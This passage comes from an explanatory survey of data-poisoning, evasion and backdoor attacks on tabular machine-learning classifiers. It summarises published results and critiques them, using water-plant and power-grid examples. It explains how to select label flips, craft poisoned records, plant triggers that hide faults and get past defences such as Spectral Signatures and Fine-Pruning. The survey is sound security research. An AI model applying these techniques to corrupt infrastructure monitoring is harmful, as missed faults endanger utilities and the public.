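Trying every combination of records is infeasible. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) calculates that there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick 10 records out of 1,000. For 4,000 records out of 40,000, the number has more than 5,600 digits, and each combination needs its own training run. Xiao and colleagues class the problem as NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time as the dataset grows. Picking the most harmful label flips one at a time can also miss the most harmful set, because the effect of each flip depends on the others. The first few wrong labels in a region may have no effect until one more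 makes them the majority and changes the prediction there. All practical attacks therefore settle for an approximate solution.

### Flipping labels on a support vector machine

A support vector machine computes a score f(x) for each record and classifies the record by the score's sign. The training algorithm searches for the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes, with a penalty for records inside the gap or on the wrong side. The penalty, called the hinge loss, is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where y is the record's label, +1 or −1. The boundary is straight in the simplest version, but it can curve if the machine uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two records are.

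The adversarial label flip attack, or alfa, dates from 2012. It replaces the two-level problem with an easier one, in which the attacker looks for labels that a newly trained machine would fit well but the original machine fits badly. If such labels exist, the new boundary must lie far from the old one. However, alfa does not directly maximise the error on clean data.

To choose which labels to flip, alfa lists every record twice, once with its true label and once with the opposite label, and gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much the flipped copy counts. It then alternates between two easy calculations. It trains a support vector machine on the weighted records, then holds that machine fixed while it shifts the weights toward the flips that help the attack most. Once the weights settle, alfa flips the labels of the L records with the largest weights. Fractional weights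 make this fast because alfa doesn't have to search through combinations of flips.

A record on the correct side of the boundary with a score of 3 has a hinge loss of 0 under its true label and 4 under the opposite label. A record on the boundary has a loss of 1 under either label. The search therefore starts with records deep inside their own class. Later rounds also account for which flips the retrained classifier can fit, which favours groups of flips that it can fit with a single shift of the boundary.

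Xiao and colleagues tested alfa and three related attacks on five public datasets, using 500 training records and 500 test records from each. With 20% of the labels flipped, the four attacks raised the error close to 50% in most cases, which is no better than guessing. Flipping the same number of labels at random barely raised it to 30%. Flipping the labels of records nearest to the decision boundary was no more effective than random flipping, and flipping those farthest from it generally wasn't either.

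A smaller test used 200 artificial records and a curved boundary. The strongest of the four attacks, which builds up groups of flips that reinforce each other, raised the error from 2.5% to 21.75% with 20 flips. The increase was about twice the flip rate, as expected from the argument about regions. This attack took much more computing time than alfa.

The attacker in these experiments knows the training data and the classifier's settings exactly. The training sets are also tiny, which makes even random label flips look harmful.

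### A faster search on ten tables

Chang, Dobbie and Wicker's *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data* (2023) applies the same idea to neural networks. Their attack, FALFA, starts by flipping labels at random and training a second network on the result. It then compares this poisoned network with the clean one on each record, using the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability that the record is a fault. If the clean network gives a record a probability of 0.05 and the poisoned network gives it 0.30, the log-odds have risen from −2.94 to −0.85, so labelling that record as a fault gains 2.1. FALFA picks the flips with the largest gains within the budget, retrains the poisoned network and repeats until the labels stop changing. In effect, each round reinforces mistakes that the poisoned network has already begun to make.

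Given the two networks, choosing which labels to flip is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Ranking the records by gain would give the same answer, since every flip counts equally toward the limit. FALFA needed two rounds on average and alfa more than five. On CMC, a table with 1,178 training records, FALFA took 22 seconds and alfa 406, but on the smallest table FALFA took 5 seconds and alfa 7.

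Chang and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels in each of ten public tabular datasets and repeated every experiment five times. The table below gives the accuracy lost on clean test data, in percentage points. The averages are calculated from the published figures.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Random flips | alfa | FALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 76.5 | 0.8 | 9.5 | 7.7 |
| Australian | 81.9 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 8.3 |
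| Banknote | 100.0 | 1.4 | 10.9 | 10.3 |
| Breastcancer | 95.0 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| CMC | 77.5 | −0.2 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| HTRU2 | 92.6 | 0.7 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| Phoneme | 85.6 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 11.6 |
| Ringnorm | 97.8 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Texture | 99.8 | 0.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Yeast | 65.8 | −0.2 | 10.4 | 2.3 |
| Average | | 1.0 | 7.4 | 7.6 |

This is the clearest evidence on tabular data that choosing which labels to flip matters, since the chosen flips did more than seven times as much damage on average as random ones. Still, no loss came near the 20 points possible in theory. On Yeast, which is hard to classify even with clean labels, FALFA's loss of 2.3 points had a standard deviation of 4.6, so the attack may have had no effect. The comparison between alfa and FALFA is rough, because Chang and colleagues ran alfa on support vector machines and FALFA on neural networks.

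They also found that chosen flips are harder to notice. When labels are flipped at random, training and test accuracy both fall, because no simple rule fits scattered errors. An engineer may take the drop in training accuracy as a warning. Flips chosen by alfa or FALFA form a pattern that the model can learn, so training accuracy stays about the same. On Yeast, which is a hard problem, training accuracy even rose with the poison rate, making the problem look easy.

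### Moving an injected record along a gradient

An attacker who injects a record can also choose its readings. Readings vary continuously, so the attacker can calculate which small change would do the most harm, make it, and repeat. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed how to do this even though the model has to be retrained after every change.

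The method works because only the records on the edge of the gap, inside it or on the wrong side affect a support vector machine's boundary, each with a weight between 0 and a fixed limit C. As long as the same records stay on the edge, a small movement of the injected record changes the weights smoothly, and a set of linear equations gives the rate of change. The attacker uses this rate to calculate the gradient, the direction in which changing the record's readings raises the loss on a separate validation sample fastest. The attacker copies a real record and flips its label, then repeatedly moves the copy a short step along the gradient and updates the machine until the loss stops rising. This finds a good position for the record but not necessarily the best one.

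The experiment used pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the example runs, a single injected image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run started with an image whose label had been flipped, then altered the image itself, which did far more damage than the flip alone. By the end of one run, the injected 7 had begun to look like a 1.

These machines had straight boundaries, which gave the injected record unusual power because a record's pull on a straight boundary grows with the size of its readings. Biggio and colleagues therefore had to limit how far the record could move. In the pump classifier's data, a record moved too far would be something like a row with a tank level of 400 metres, which a simple range check would reject. With RBF, the most common kernel for curved boundaries, the similarity of two records is never above 1, so no single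 record can pull harder than C.

Chang and colleagues tested this attack with the RBF kernel on their ten tables. Adding poisoned records equal to 10% of the clean set lowered accuracy by a median of only 1.75 points. The exception was CMC, where accuracy fell by 15.1 points and the attack took more than two hours. The larger training sets, of 455 to 1,600 records, probably also made the attack weaker than it was on the digits.

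### Why decision trees need a different attack

A decision tree classifies a record through a series of questions, such as whether the motor current is above 12 amps. At each point, the training algorithm picks the question, or split, with the highest information gain, meaning the one that best separates the classes. Changing an injected record's current from 11.2 to 11.3 amps usually leaves the tree's predictions on the test records unchanged. At some point, a slightly larger change gives a different split the highest gain, and the predictions change abruptly. Plotted against the injected reading, the error therefore forms a series of flat steps. The gradient is zero on each step, so it doesn't show the attacker which way to change the reading.

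An attacker who only flips labels can instead train a new tree for each possible flip, keep the flip that lowers accuracy most, and repeat. Calzavara and colleagues calculate that choosing 500 flips this way in a table of 5,000 records would require training up to 2.5 million trees. Their attack, Timber, makes the same choices with less computation, because flipping one label rarely changes the splits near the top of a tree, which depend on many records.

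For each split, Timber calculates in advance how a flip would change the information gain. There are four cases, since the record is either positive or negative and lies on either the left or the right of the split. In one of the paper's examples, flipping a positive record on the left lowers the gain from 0.16 to 0.05, so a split that now has a higher gain would replace it. Timber follows the record down the tree to the first split that its flip would change and retrains only the part below. If that branch holds 400 of 1,000 records, the retraining uses 40% of the data. A quicker version starts with the records that take the least computation to test and accepts the first flip that lowers accuracy.

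Calzavara and colleagues attacked random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, on four public tables. They used small forests of 2 to 15 trees and allowed the attacker to flip up to 10% of the training labels, all in the positive class. The F1 scores and running times at 10% were:

| Dataset | F1, clean | F1, Timber | F1, quick version | Time, plain search | Time, Timber | Time, quick version |
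|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.34 | over 10 h | 1 h 41 min | 29 min |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 3 h 21 min | 2 h 59 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 6 h 55 min | 3 h 7 min | 15 min |
| Breast-Cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 2 min 38 s | 3 min 23 s | 37 s |

On Musk2, the quick version did more damage than the full search, so choosing the most damaging label flip at each step doesn't always produce the most damaging set of flips.

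These losses are large, but it is hard to tell how much of them came from the choice of records. The budget is a share of the whole table, while all the flips are in the positive class. If a fifth of the records were positive, a 10% budget would relabel half of them, and even random flips on that scale would severely reduce recall. Calzavara and colleagues tried random flips but left out the results because the attack performed poorly, and they don't say whether those flips were also limited to the positive class. They report two attacks that choose records without using the forest. On Musk2, the better of these lowered F1 to 0.49, so using the forest lowered it by at most another 0.15.

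Timber doesn't extend easily to gradient boosting, where each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. A single flipped label can change the whole sequence of trees, so retraining one small branch isn't enough.

### Poisoned events from the power grid

Phasor measurement units are grid sensors that record voltage and current waveforms many times a second. In *Feature Collusion Attack on PMU Data-driven Event Classification*, Ghasemkhani, Haridas and colleagues tested an injection attack on real data that 23 of these units recorded in the western US grid over 2016 and 2017. They extracted a 15-second window around each of 7,389 events. They used 5,486 events to train classifiers to tell frequency events, line outages and transformer outages apart, and the other 1,903 to test them.

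The attack, called feature collision, makes an event of one type look to a model like an event of another type while its signals barely change. The attacker takes a real event X_b, the base, and a target event X_t of a different type, and looks for the signal X that minimises

‖f(X) − f(X_t)‖² + β‖X − X_b‖²

Here f is the output of a substitute neural network that the attacker trains. The first term brings the network's output for X close to its output for the target, the second keeps X close to the base event, and β sets the balance between them. The attacker adds X to the training set with the base event's label. A classifier trained on many such events learns to give the base label to real events of the target type.

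The clean random forest was right 92.87% of the time and the clean neural network 75.23%. Poisoning lowered their accuracy, in percent, to:

| Label of the poison | Type it imitates | Forest, 500 added | Forest, 1,000 added | Network, 500 added | Network, 1,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line outage | Frequency | 61.90 | 50.89 | 35.60 | 24.21 |
| Line outage | Transformer outage | 70.74 | 61.56 | 48.90 | 33.87 |
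| Frequency | Line outage | 84.14 | 72.42 | 64.44 | 55.47 |
| Frequency | Transformer outage | 75.95 | 70.74 | 57.89 | 49.12 |
| Transformer outage | Line outage | 74.61 | 66.19 | 56.31 | 41.48 |
| Transformer outage | Frequency | 76.45 | 72.74 | 60.90 | 52.86 |

Adding 500 poisoned events makes 8.4% of the final training set poisoned, and adding 1,000 makes it 15.4%. At the higher rate, the forest lost 20 to 42 points.

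The largest losses are hard to explain by errors on frequency events alone. These events make up about 32% of the training data. If their share of the test set is similar, a forest that misclassified all of them and was otherwise unchanged would lose at most 32 points, not 42. The poison must have damaged the other classes too, but Ghasemkhani and colleagues report only overall accuracy. They also have no baseline with random flips or with unaltered events under wrong labels, so we can't tell from the experiment what the careful crafting added.

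Ghasemkhani and colleagues call the attack black-box because it doesn't need the real classifier, but it assumes the attacker has full access to the sensor data and event logs and can insert events into the training set. In their description, the attacker also takes target events from the test set. In a real grid, these would be future events the attacker couldn't have seen.

### When choosing gains little

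The advantage of choosing which records to poison depends on knowing the type of model. When Butt and colleagues flipped labels near the decision boundary, they ruined two models with simple boundaries but left the random forest and XGBoost as accurate as before. Xiao and colleagues found that flipping the labels of records farthest from the boundary worked well against straight boundaries and poorly against curved ones. An attacker who can flip only a limited number of labels could therefore waste many of them by guessing the wrong type of model.

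An attacker's smaller mistakes about the model matter less. Koh and colleagues designed attacks on a spam filter for one strength of regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. They then trained the filter with a tenth of that strength. One attack still produced a test error of 22%, compared with 3% on clean data, but the error from another fell below 10%.

Filters that remove outliers also reduce the advantage of choosing which labels to flip. Koh and colleagues tested a variant of alfa that adds records with flipped labels to the training set and found it "significantly less effective" than attacks that also choose the readings. They suggest that when the defender removes outliers, an attacker must control the readings to do great damage with few records.

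Harmful readings are harder to choose in a plant because physical laws link the columns. A gradient method treats every column as free to vary independently, so the row it produces may break an equation like the one in Arzamasov's simulated grid. An attacker could change several columns together to keep the equation true. One exact equation among four columns still leaves three independent directions of change, so the attack remains nearly as effective unless the equation rules out the most harmful direction. In the pump table, an injected row also has to fit the tank levels before and after it.

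It is still unclear how much damage poisoned sensor data can do if the readings must stay physically consistent. Ghasemkhani and colleagues show that one poisoned signal looks much like the original, but they didn't test whether the altered voltages, currents and frequencies were still physically consistent with each other. Koh and colleagues' attack worked under a different limit, which required poisoned emails to contain whole numbers of words.

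Label flips avoid the physical checks but face a practical limit. Xiao and colleagues assume that every label is equally easy to change, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. In the pump table, one log entry covers all the rows of a breakdown, so a few scattered "normal" labels in the middle of an eight-hour fault would look odd. An attacker who edits the log would have to relabel whole breakdowns.

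That leaves far fewer choices, so the best one is easier to find. If the 2,000 fault rows come from 40 breakdowns, there are only 91,390 ways to pick four breakdowns. If the classifier trains quickly, an attacker could test every combination to find the most damaging one. The utility could run the same search to find which breakdowns its classifier depends on most.

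## How poisoning differs from altering inputs at test time

In an evasion attack, the attacker makes the pump classifier miss a fault by altering the readings it receives during the fault, without changing the training table or the model. For example, the attacker could hold the reported motor current at 11 amps while a clogged pump draws 14. The missed alarm looks the same as one caused by poisoning, but the attacker needs access to the live readings rather than the training table, and the utility has to repair something different afterwards.

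| | Evasion | Poisoning | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Readings in the rows to be classified | Labels or readings in training rows, or extra rows | Training rows first, then the rows to be classified |
| When | While the model is in use | Before training or retraining | Both |
| Access needed | Live readings | The historian, the log or the label file | Training data once, live readings at each use |
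| How long the damage lasts | As long as the attacker keeps altering readings | Until the utility trains on clean data | Until the utility trains on clean data |
| Which predictions go wrong | Only those for altered rows | Any, or those for a chosen group | Only those for rows with the trigger |
| What repairs it | Restoring honest readings | Removing the poisoned records and retraining | The same, or removing the backdoor from the trained model |

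An attacker who uses evasion to hide an eight-hour breakdown has to alter 48 consecutive rows as they arrive, and the first unaltered row may raise the alarm. With poisoning, they can edit the archive months earlier and leave before the pump clogs. However, they have to wait for the next training run, and an engineer may remove the poisoned rows before then.

*Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems* (Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2019 case in Kansas in which a former employee used a login that nobody had revoked to remotely disable a water district's sterilising process. An attacker with a login like that could alter inputs at test time if it gave access to the live signals, or poison the training data if it gave access to the historian.

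Poisoning can also harm more people than evasion. If a vendor trains one classifier on pooled records from 30 utilities, corrupted records from one of them can cause missed faults at all 30, whereas evasion at one utility harms only that utility.

An evasion attack ends once the utility restores accurate readings, although the model remains vulnerable. Restoring the readings doesn't undo poisoning, so the utility has to find the corrupted rows and retrain, or go back to a model it trained before the corruption.

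### A search with the model held fixed

Let x be the readings in one row, y its correct class and f the trained classifier. The attacker looks for a change δ to the readings and solves

choose δ to maximise ℓ(f(x + δ), y)

where δ changes no column by more than ε

The loss ℓ measures how wrong the classifier's output is, and ε is the attacker's limit. Unlike the poisoner's problem, this one has only one level, because f never changes. The attacker can score a candidate change by running the model on one row, so evasion takes much less computation than poisoning.

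The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which dates from 2014, solves the problem in one step. It calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to each reading, which shows whether raising or lowering that reading makes the classifier more wrong. It then moves every reading by the full ε in the harmful direction:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of ℓ with respect to x)

Suppose a logistic regression predicts faults from four columns scaled from 0 to 1, with weights of 6, −4, 3 and −2. It gives a faulty row a probability of 0.80, or log-odds of 1.39. With ε = 0.1, FGSM lowers the first and third readings by 0.1 and raises the other two by 0.1. The log-odds fall by 0.1 × (6 + 4 + 3 + 2) = 1.5, to −0.11. The probability falls to 0.47, so the row no longer raises an alarm at a threshold of 0.5.

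For logistic regression, no other change within the limit does more damage than this one. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the row moves, so one large step may miss the best direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many small steps and moves the row back within the limit whenever a step takes it outside.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) alters only a few columns. It calculates the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how each reading affects each class's score. It then ranks the readings by how strongly they push the row towards the attacker's chosen class. It changes the highest-ranked readings by a set amount, recalculates and repeats until the prediction changes or it has altered the permitted share of columns. In the example above, changing only the first reading would be enough, but it would have to fall by more than 0.23.

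The choice between FGSM and JSMA depends on which sensors the attacker controls. FGSM requires control of all of them, while JSMA may require only one or two but has to change their readings more. Neither works directly on decision trees, which provide no useful gradient, so an attacker would need a substitute model.

The limits used in experiments can allow large physical changes. If a tank's level ranges over 4 metres, ε = 0.05 allows a change of 20 centimetres and ε = 0.3 allows 1.2 metres. In the pump station, where inflow normally raises the level by a few centimetres between readings, even a 20-centimetre change would stand out unless the attacker also adjusted the flow readings or introduced the change slowly.

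### Both attacks on one water plant

Moradpoor and colleagues tried poisoning and evasion on the same data, which came from a simulated water treatment plant. The simulation copies a small laboratory rig in which hot water represents chlorine. It follows a week of water demand for a small city. The simulated intruders overwrote the controller's memory to change the target tank level, the target temperature or several sensor values.

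The simulation produced more than 3.1 million records. The researchers used 120,000 of them, half normal and half attacks, with 96,000 for training and 24,000 for testing. They reduced the eight columns to four: temperature, tank level, cold-water flow and cold-water pump voltage. The test set has 11,993 normal records and 12,007 attacks, so the split was probably random, and near-copies of training rows may have ended up in the test set.

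The researchers tested both kinds of attack only on logistic regression. They tested the support vector machine only against label flips and the neural network only against evasion. When they chose which labels to flip, they picked the records farthest from the decision boundary.

| Model | Condition | Attacks missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Clean | 12 | 0.755 |
| Logistic regression | Random flips | 11,993 | 0.490 |
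| Logistic regression | Chosen flips | 9,683 | 0.655 |
| Logistic regression | JSMA | – | 0.703 |
| Logistic regression | FGSM | – | 0.423 |
| Support vector machine | Clean | 0 | 0.802 |
| Support vector machine | Random flips | All | 0.493 |
| Support vector machine | Chosen flips | 9,274 | 0.653 |
| Neural network | Clean | – | 0.990 |
| Neural network | JSMA | – | 0.720 |
| Neural network | FGSM | – | 0.743 |

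Judged by missed attacks, random flips look more harmful than chosen ones, which contradicts the earlier evidence. The flip rate probably explains this. Moradpoor and colleagues raised it from 0 to 70% in steps of ten percentage points, but they don't state which rate produced the counts for either kind of flip. They report that chosen flips began to do damage below 50% and random flips only at higher rates. A complete collapse under random flips therefore probably comes from a rate of 50% or more.

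A collapse at such rates is expected, because above 50% most labels are wrong and a classifier that learns them well misclassifies most records. The AUC suggests that the rate was close to 50%. If most labels had been reversed, the ranking of the scores would have reversed too, and the AUC would have fallen from 0.755 to about 0.245. The reported 0.49 is what a model would score after learning from labels that carry no information. This is an inference, and the paper reports only an "average" AUC without explaining what it averages.

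The count of 11,993 missed attacks is also suspect. A model that catches no attacks should miss all 12,007 of them, and 11,993 is the number of normal records in the test set. The figure may instead be the number of normal records that the model flagged as attacks. At a flip rate of 50%, logistic regression gives almost every row the same score, so a slight surplus of one label can determine whether it classifies every row as normal or every row as an attack.

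As Moradpoor and colleagues flipped more labels at random, accuracy fell faster than recall, which they attribute to false alarms rising first. When they chose which labels to flip, recall fell first and stayed below accuracy, so the models missed more and more attacks. The support vector machine withstood more of these chosen flips than logistic regression did. Its boundary can curve, so this result agrees with Xiao and colleagues' finding that flipping the farthest labels works best against straight boundaries.

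The clean models were poor detectors. Logistic regression missed only 12 attacks because it flagged so much. The paper gives false alarms only as ratios, with logistic regression raising about nine times as many as the neural network and the support vector machine about six times as many. But the AUC implies a minimum number. Every attack that a model catches scores higher than every normal record it passes, so the AUC can't be lower than the recall multiplied by the share of normal records passed. With a recall of 0.999 and an AUC of 0.755, logistic regression passed at most 76% of the normal records and raised false alarms on at least 24%, or about 2,900. At one reading every ten minutes, that would be about 35 false alarms a day.

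In the evasion tests, the researchers altered the test records and left the models unchanged. They set ε for FGSM between 0.05 and 0.3, so at the upper end every reading could move by 30% of its range. FGSM lowered logistic regression's AUC to 0.423, worse than guessing. This can happen because FGSM both lowers the scores of attacks and raises the scores of normal records. A real intruder would gain little from raising the scores of normal records, unless they wanted to cause false alarms. Recall fell faster than accuracy under FGSM, but accuracy fell faster under JSMA.

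The JSMA settings are unclear because the researchers say in one place that they fixed the share of altered columns at 0.1 and varied the size of the change, and in another that they varied the share. A tenth of four columns is less than one, so the software must have altered a larger share to have any effect.

Moradpoor and colleagues conclude that the neural network resisted evasion better than logistic regression, whose accuracy dropped more quickly. The AUC supports this for FGSM, under which the network scored 0.743 and logistic regression 0.423. Under JSMA the two models had similar AUCs, 0.720 and 0.703, even though the network had started much higher. The researchers also report that JSMA caused the larger drop in the share of attacks the network detected, while FGSM caused the larger rise in the share it missed. These findings can't both be true, because the two shares add up to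 one.

The experiment can't show whether poisoning or evasion is worse, because there is no common scale for comparing the effort of flipping half of 96,000 labels with that of shifting four live readings by up to 30% of their range. The experiment also didn't test random changes of the same size as FGSM's, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from choosing the direction of the changes.

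### Backdoors combine the two

To use a backdoor, an attacker must first poison the training set and then put the trigger into a live row. For the trigger described earlier, a pump speed of exactly 1,234 revolutions per minute, they could add 400 fault rows with that speed to the pump table and label them all normal. Later, they could hide any fault by making the speed sensor report 1,234.

The utility's usual tests would probably not reveal the backdoor. Real rows almost never have that exact speed, so the clean test set contains few or no triggers and the confusion matrix barely changes. Researchers measure backdoors by the attack success rate, which is the share of rows containing the trigger that the model classifies as the attacker intended. A utility can't calculate this rate without knowing the trigger.

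*Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack called Tabdoor on tables of forest types, particle collisions, loans and astronomical objects. The main targets were TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer, three neural networks designed for tables. The attacker knew the training data but not the model.

The simplest version of Tabdoor sets one column to a value above its normal maximum, by 10% of the column's range. With a poison rate of 3%, even the least effective column gave a success rate near 100% in all but one case, and clean accuracy barely changed. Using two or three columns helped only a little. Because an out-of-range value is easy to spot, Pleiter and colleagues also built a trigger from the most common value in each of three important columns, a combination that didn't occur in any clean row. This trigger needed a poison rate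 of up to 3%. Its success rate was about 100% in most cases, but averaged only 90% for SAINT on the astronomical data.

Pleiter and colleagues also tried a clean-label version, which puts the trigger only into rows that already belong to the class the attacker wants. The labels stay correct, but the model still learns to associate the trigger with that class. On the forest data, this attack on TabNet required 121 poisoned records, compared with 37 when the attacker could also change labels. They report the 121 records as a rate of nearly 2% because they divide by the 6,075 training records in the target class. As a share of the whole training set, the rate is about 0.03%.

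The success rate on the particle data deserves less weight as evidence of poisoning, because the trigger made of common values already led a clean model to predict the target class in most cases. Much of that success is therefore evasion, and only a comparison with an unpoisoned model can separate it from the effect of poisoning.

Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, extended backdoors to columns that hold categories instead of numbers. Their method gives each category a number based on how often it occurs:

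r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1)

Here c is the number of rows in the category and c_max the number in the most common one. If a pump ran in automatic mode in 30,000 rows and in manual mode in 10,000, automatic becomes 0 and manual about 0.667. The attacker can now use gradients on every column. They train a model and search for one shift that makes the model predict the target class when added to many rows. Penalties in the search keep the altered rows close to common values. The attacker then adds the shift to a random share of the training rows, labels those rows as the target class and converts the encoded values back into categories.

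Tajalli and colleagues tested CatBack on five public tables at poison rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. At 1%, the success rate was above 90% in most cases, and it reached 100% in some. Clean accuracy stayed close to that of the unpoisoned models. Their results on a table of census incomes show how much the trigger matters. With 2% of the records poisoned, the success rates, in percent, were:

| Model | Random valid values | Tabdoor, common values | CatBack |
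|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 86.79 | 15.16 | 99.62 |
| SAINT | 87.76 | 17.49 | 93.38 |
| TabNet | 53.02 | 2.02 | 97.11 |
| XGBoost | 99.98 | 18.61 | 99.51 |

CatBack's advantage nearly disappeared on the three larger tables, where all three triggers worked almost perfectly in most cases. CatBack also searches for a shift that already fools a clean model, so its success rates combine the effects of evasion and poisoning, as Tabdoor's do on the particle data. The random trigger is better evidence that poisoning itself works, because nobody tuned it to fool the model.

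The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's model. To attack XGBoost, the researchers designed the shift on TabNet, because boosted trees provide no gradient. They also uploaded poisoned tables to Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for training models. The attack succeeded there 97% to 100% of the time, and the service gave no warning. When the attacker could see only 10% of the data, the success rate fell to between 52% and 83% on the smallest table, which held bank marketing records. It stayed at 88% or above on the other tables.

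### Defences against backdoors

Most of the defences tested on these attacks come from image research. Spectral Signatures passes every training row through the trained network, records the activity in one of its inner layers, and looks for rows that stand out along the direction in which this activity varies most. Pleiter and colleagues found that it clearly separated most Tabdoor rows, except on the particle data. They then adapted the attack to use the most common values within the target class instead of across the whole table. This made the poisoned rows resemble real members of that class, and the defence mostly failed.

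The defence did little better against CatBack. Tajalli and colleagues gave the defence the true poison rate and allowed it to remove 1.5 times as many rows as had been poisoned. It still failed in more than 75% of cases, although it found most of the poisoned bank records.

Fine-Pruning works on the model instead of the data. It removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean records, then trains the rest briefly on clean data. Against Tabdoor on an FT-Transformer, it lowered the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 4.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 92.1%. However, the researchers had to remove half the neurons in the layers they pruned, and they knew when to stop only because they could measure the attack's success rate, which a utility couldn't do.

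Fine-Pruning brought CatBack's success rate below 26% in three of ten tests, all on FT-Transformers. In the other seven, the rate stayed above 60%. On the forest data, Fine-Pruning lowered the FT-Transformer's accuracy by about 17 points, and the backdoor still worked 98.7% of the time.

Two further defences, Neural Cleanse and Beatrix, found none of the CatBack backdoors. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that the model can be made to predict with an unusually small change to its inputs, while Beatrix looks for unusual correlations inside the network. General outlier filters also failed. On the census table, which had 520 poisoned rows, one filter flagged 520 rows, all of them clean.

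Retraining gave mixed results. To imitate natural drift, Tajalli and colleagues shifted the values in a quarter of the columns for a quarter of the training rows, then retrained the models. CatBack's success rate fell to 19% and 24% in two tests on TabNet but stayed at 99% and 92% on SAINT. They suggest scheduled retraining as a partial remedy, but it would be unreliable because the poisoned rows stay in the training set.

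### Triggers made from real traffic

In Tabdoor and CatBack, the attacker can write values directly into the training table. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who can only send extra traffic over a network. This attacker can't alter or delete existing traffic or change any label.

Each row in Severi and colleagues' main tables summarises one computer's connections over 30 seconds, with columns such as the number of packets and the total bytes sent. A trigger therefore can't be an arbitrary set of values, because real connections have to produce them together. The attacker first works out which columns matter most to the classifier, by querying it or analysing a substitute. They then choose ideal values for those columns, look for a real row that comes close, and use the connections behind it as the trigger. To make the trigger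 less conspicuous, the researchers also generated traffic from a statistical model of how the fields in a connection record depend on each other.

The attack reportedly works on both gradient boosting and neural networks at poison rates as low as 0.1%, which would be 40 rows in the pump table.

The same idea could apply to a plant. Someone who can operate a bypass valve could open it briefly at night, in a pattern that never occurs otherwise, while the station runs normally. The readings would be accurate and satisfy every physical equation, and the label "normal" would be correct. The classifier might then learn to treat that pattern as a sign of normal operation. Nobody has shown this on water or power data, and a pattern strong enough to outweigh the signs of a real fault might be hard to produce with one valve.

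### Models that read labelled rows at prediction time

The distinction between training and use does not hold for tabular foundation models such as TabPFN. Their developers train them once on a large collection of tables. A utility then supplies its own labelled rows, called the context, together with each new row to classify. The model predicts the new row's class from the context, without further training.

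Corrupting the context is poisoning in that the attacker changes labelled examples, but it takes effect as quickly as evasion. If the pump station drew its context from the historian for each prediction, a changed label could cause a missed fault ten minutes later. Repair is also quick, because once the utility replaces the corrupted rows, the next prediction no longer uses them.

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) compared several attacks on two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. They used two network traffic datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT, the second of which comes from connected devices. Each context had 2,000 rows, half of them attack traffic, and each test set had 1,000 rows. They first removed exact duplicates, which made up 41% of N-BaIoT, and any column that could separate the classes almost perfectly by itself. They repeated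 every test five times.

Relabelling attack rows as benign did little harm at low rates. At 10%, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL were both still more than 99% accurate on CIC-IDS2017. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 was 98.9% accurate and TabICL was 88.2% accurate, with a standard deviation of 7 points for TabICL. The results on N-BaIoT were similar. It isn't clear whether the 20% is a share of the 1,000 attack rows or of the whole context, so the attacker may have changed either 200 labels or 400.

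A backdoor needed far fewer rows. The researchers added a trigger to ten rows of the context, 0.5% of the total, and labelled them benign. On CIC-IDS2017, TabPFN-2.5 then classified 95.9% of attacks carrying the trigger as benign, and TabICL 99.7%. With 40 poisoned rows, both models classified all such attacks as benign. Even with 400, accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed above 99.8%.

This crude trigger set the chosen columns ten standard deviations above their averages, and a simple range check would reject most such rows. Nassiri and colleagues list much weaker triggers among their settings but don't report separate results for them. They also don't report how often the strong trigger worked on the two models when the context was clean, so some of the success may again be evasion.

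The backdoor never worked on XGBoost, which was included for comparison. But XGBoost was trained on clean rows, so this doesn't show that it is resistant. Tabdoor and CatBack both reached success rates near 100% on XGBoost when its training data contained the poison.

An attacker who could only choose which genuine rows entered the context had almost no effect on accuracy. Nassiri and colleagues filled up to 20% of the context with correctly labelled rows closest to the opposite class. At 20%, each model's accuracy was within 0.2 points of its accuracy with a random context. Accuracy on the rows nearest to the boundary did not decline steadily either. They tried only this way of choosing rows, and a context with no examples of one kind of fault might do more harm.

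To test evasion, they trained a small neural network to imitate each model, ran a form of PGD on it for 50 steps and applied the resulting changes to the real model's inputs. They also tested random changes within the same limit, which Moradpoor and colleagues did not do. On N-BaIoT, when every column could change by up to 0.5 standard deviations, the attack changed 64.7% of XGBoost's correct predictions and random changes changed 26.1%, so calculating the direction of the changes accounted for 38.6 percentage points.

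On CIC-IDS2017, with changes limited to 0.05 standard deviations, the attack fooled TabICL more often than random noise did, by 35.1 points. With a limit of 0.5, the difference was only 0.6 points, so ordinary sensor noise of similar size could be as much of a problem as an attacker.

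## When attack records are stored as normal in water and power data

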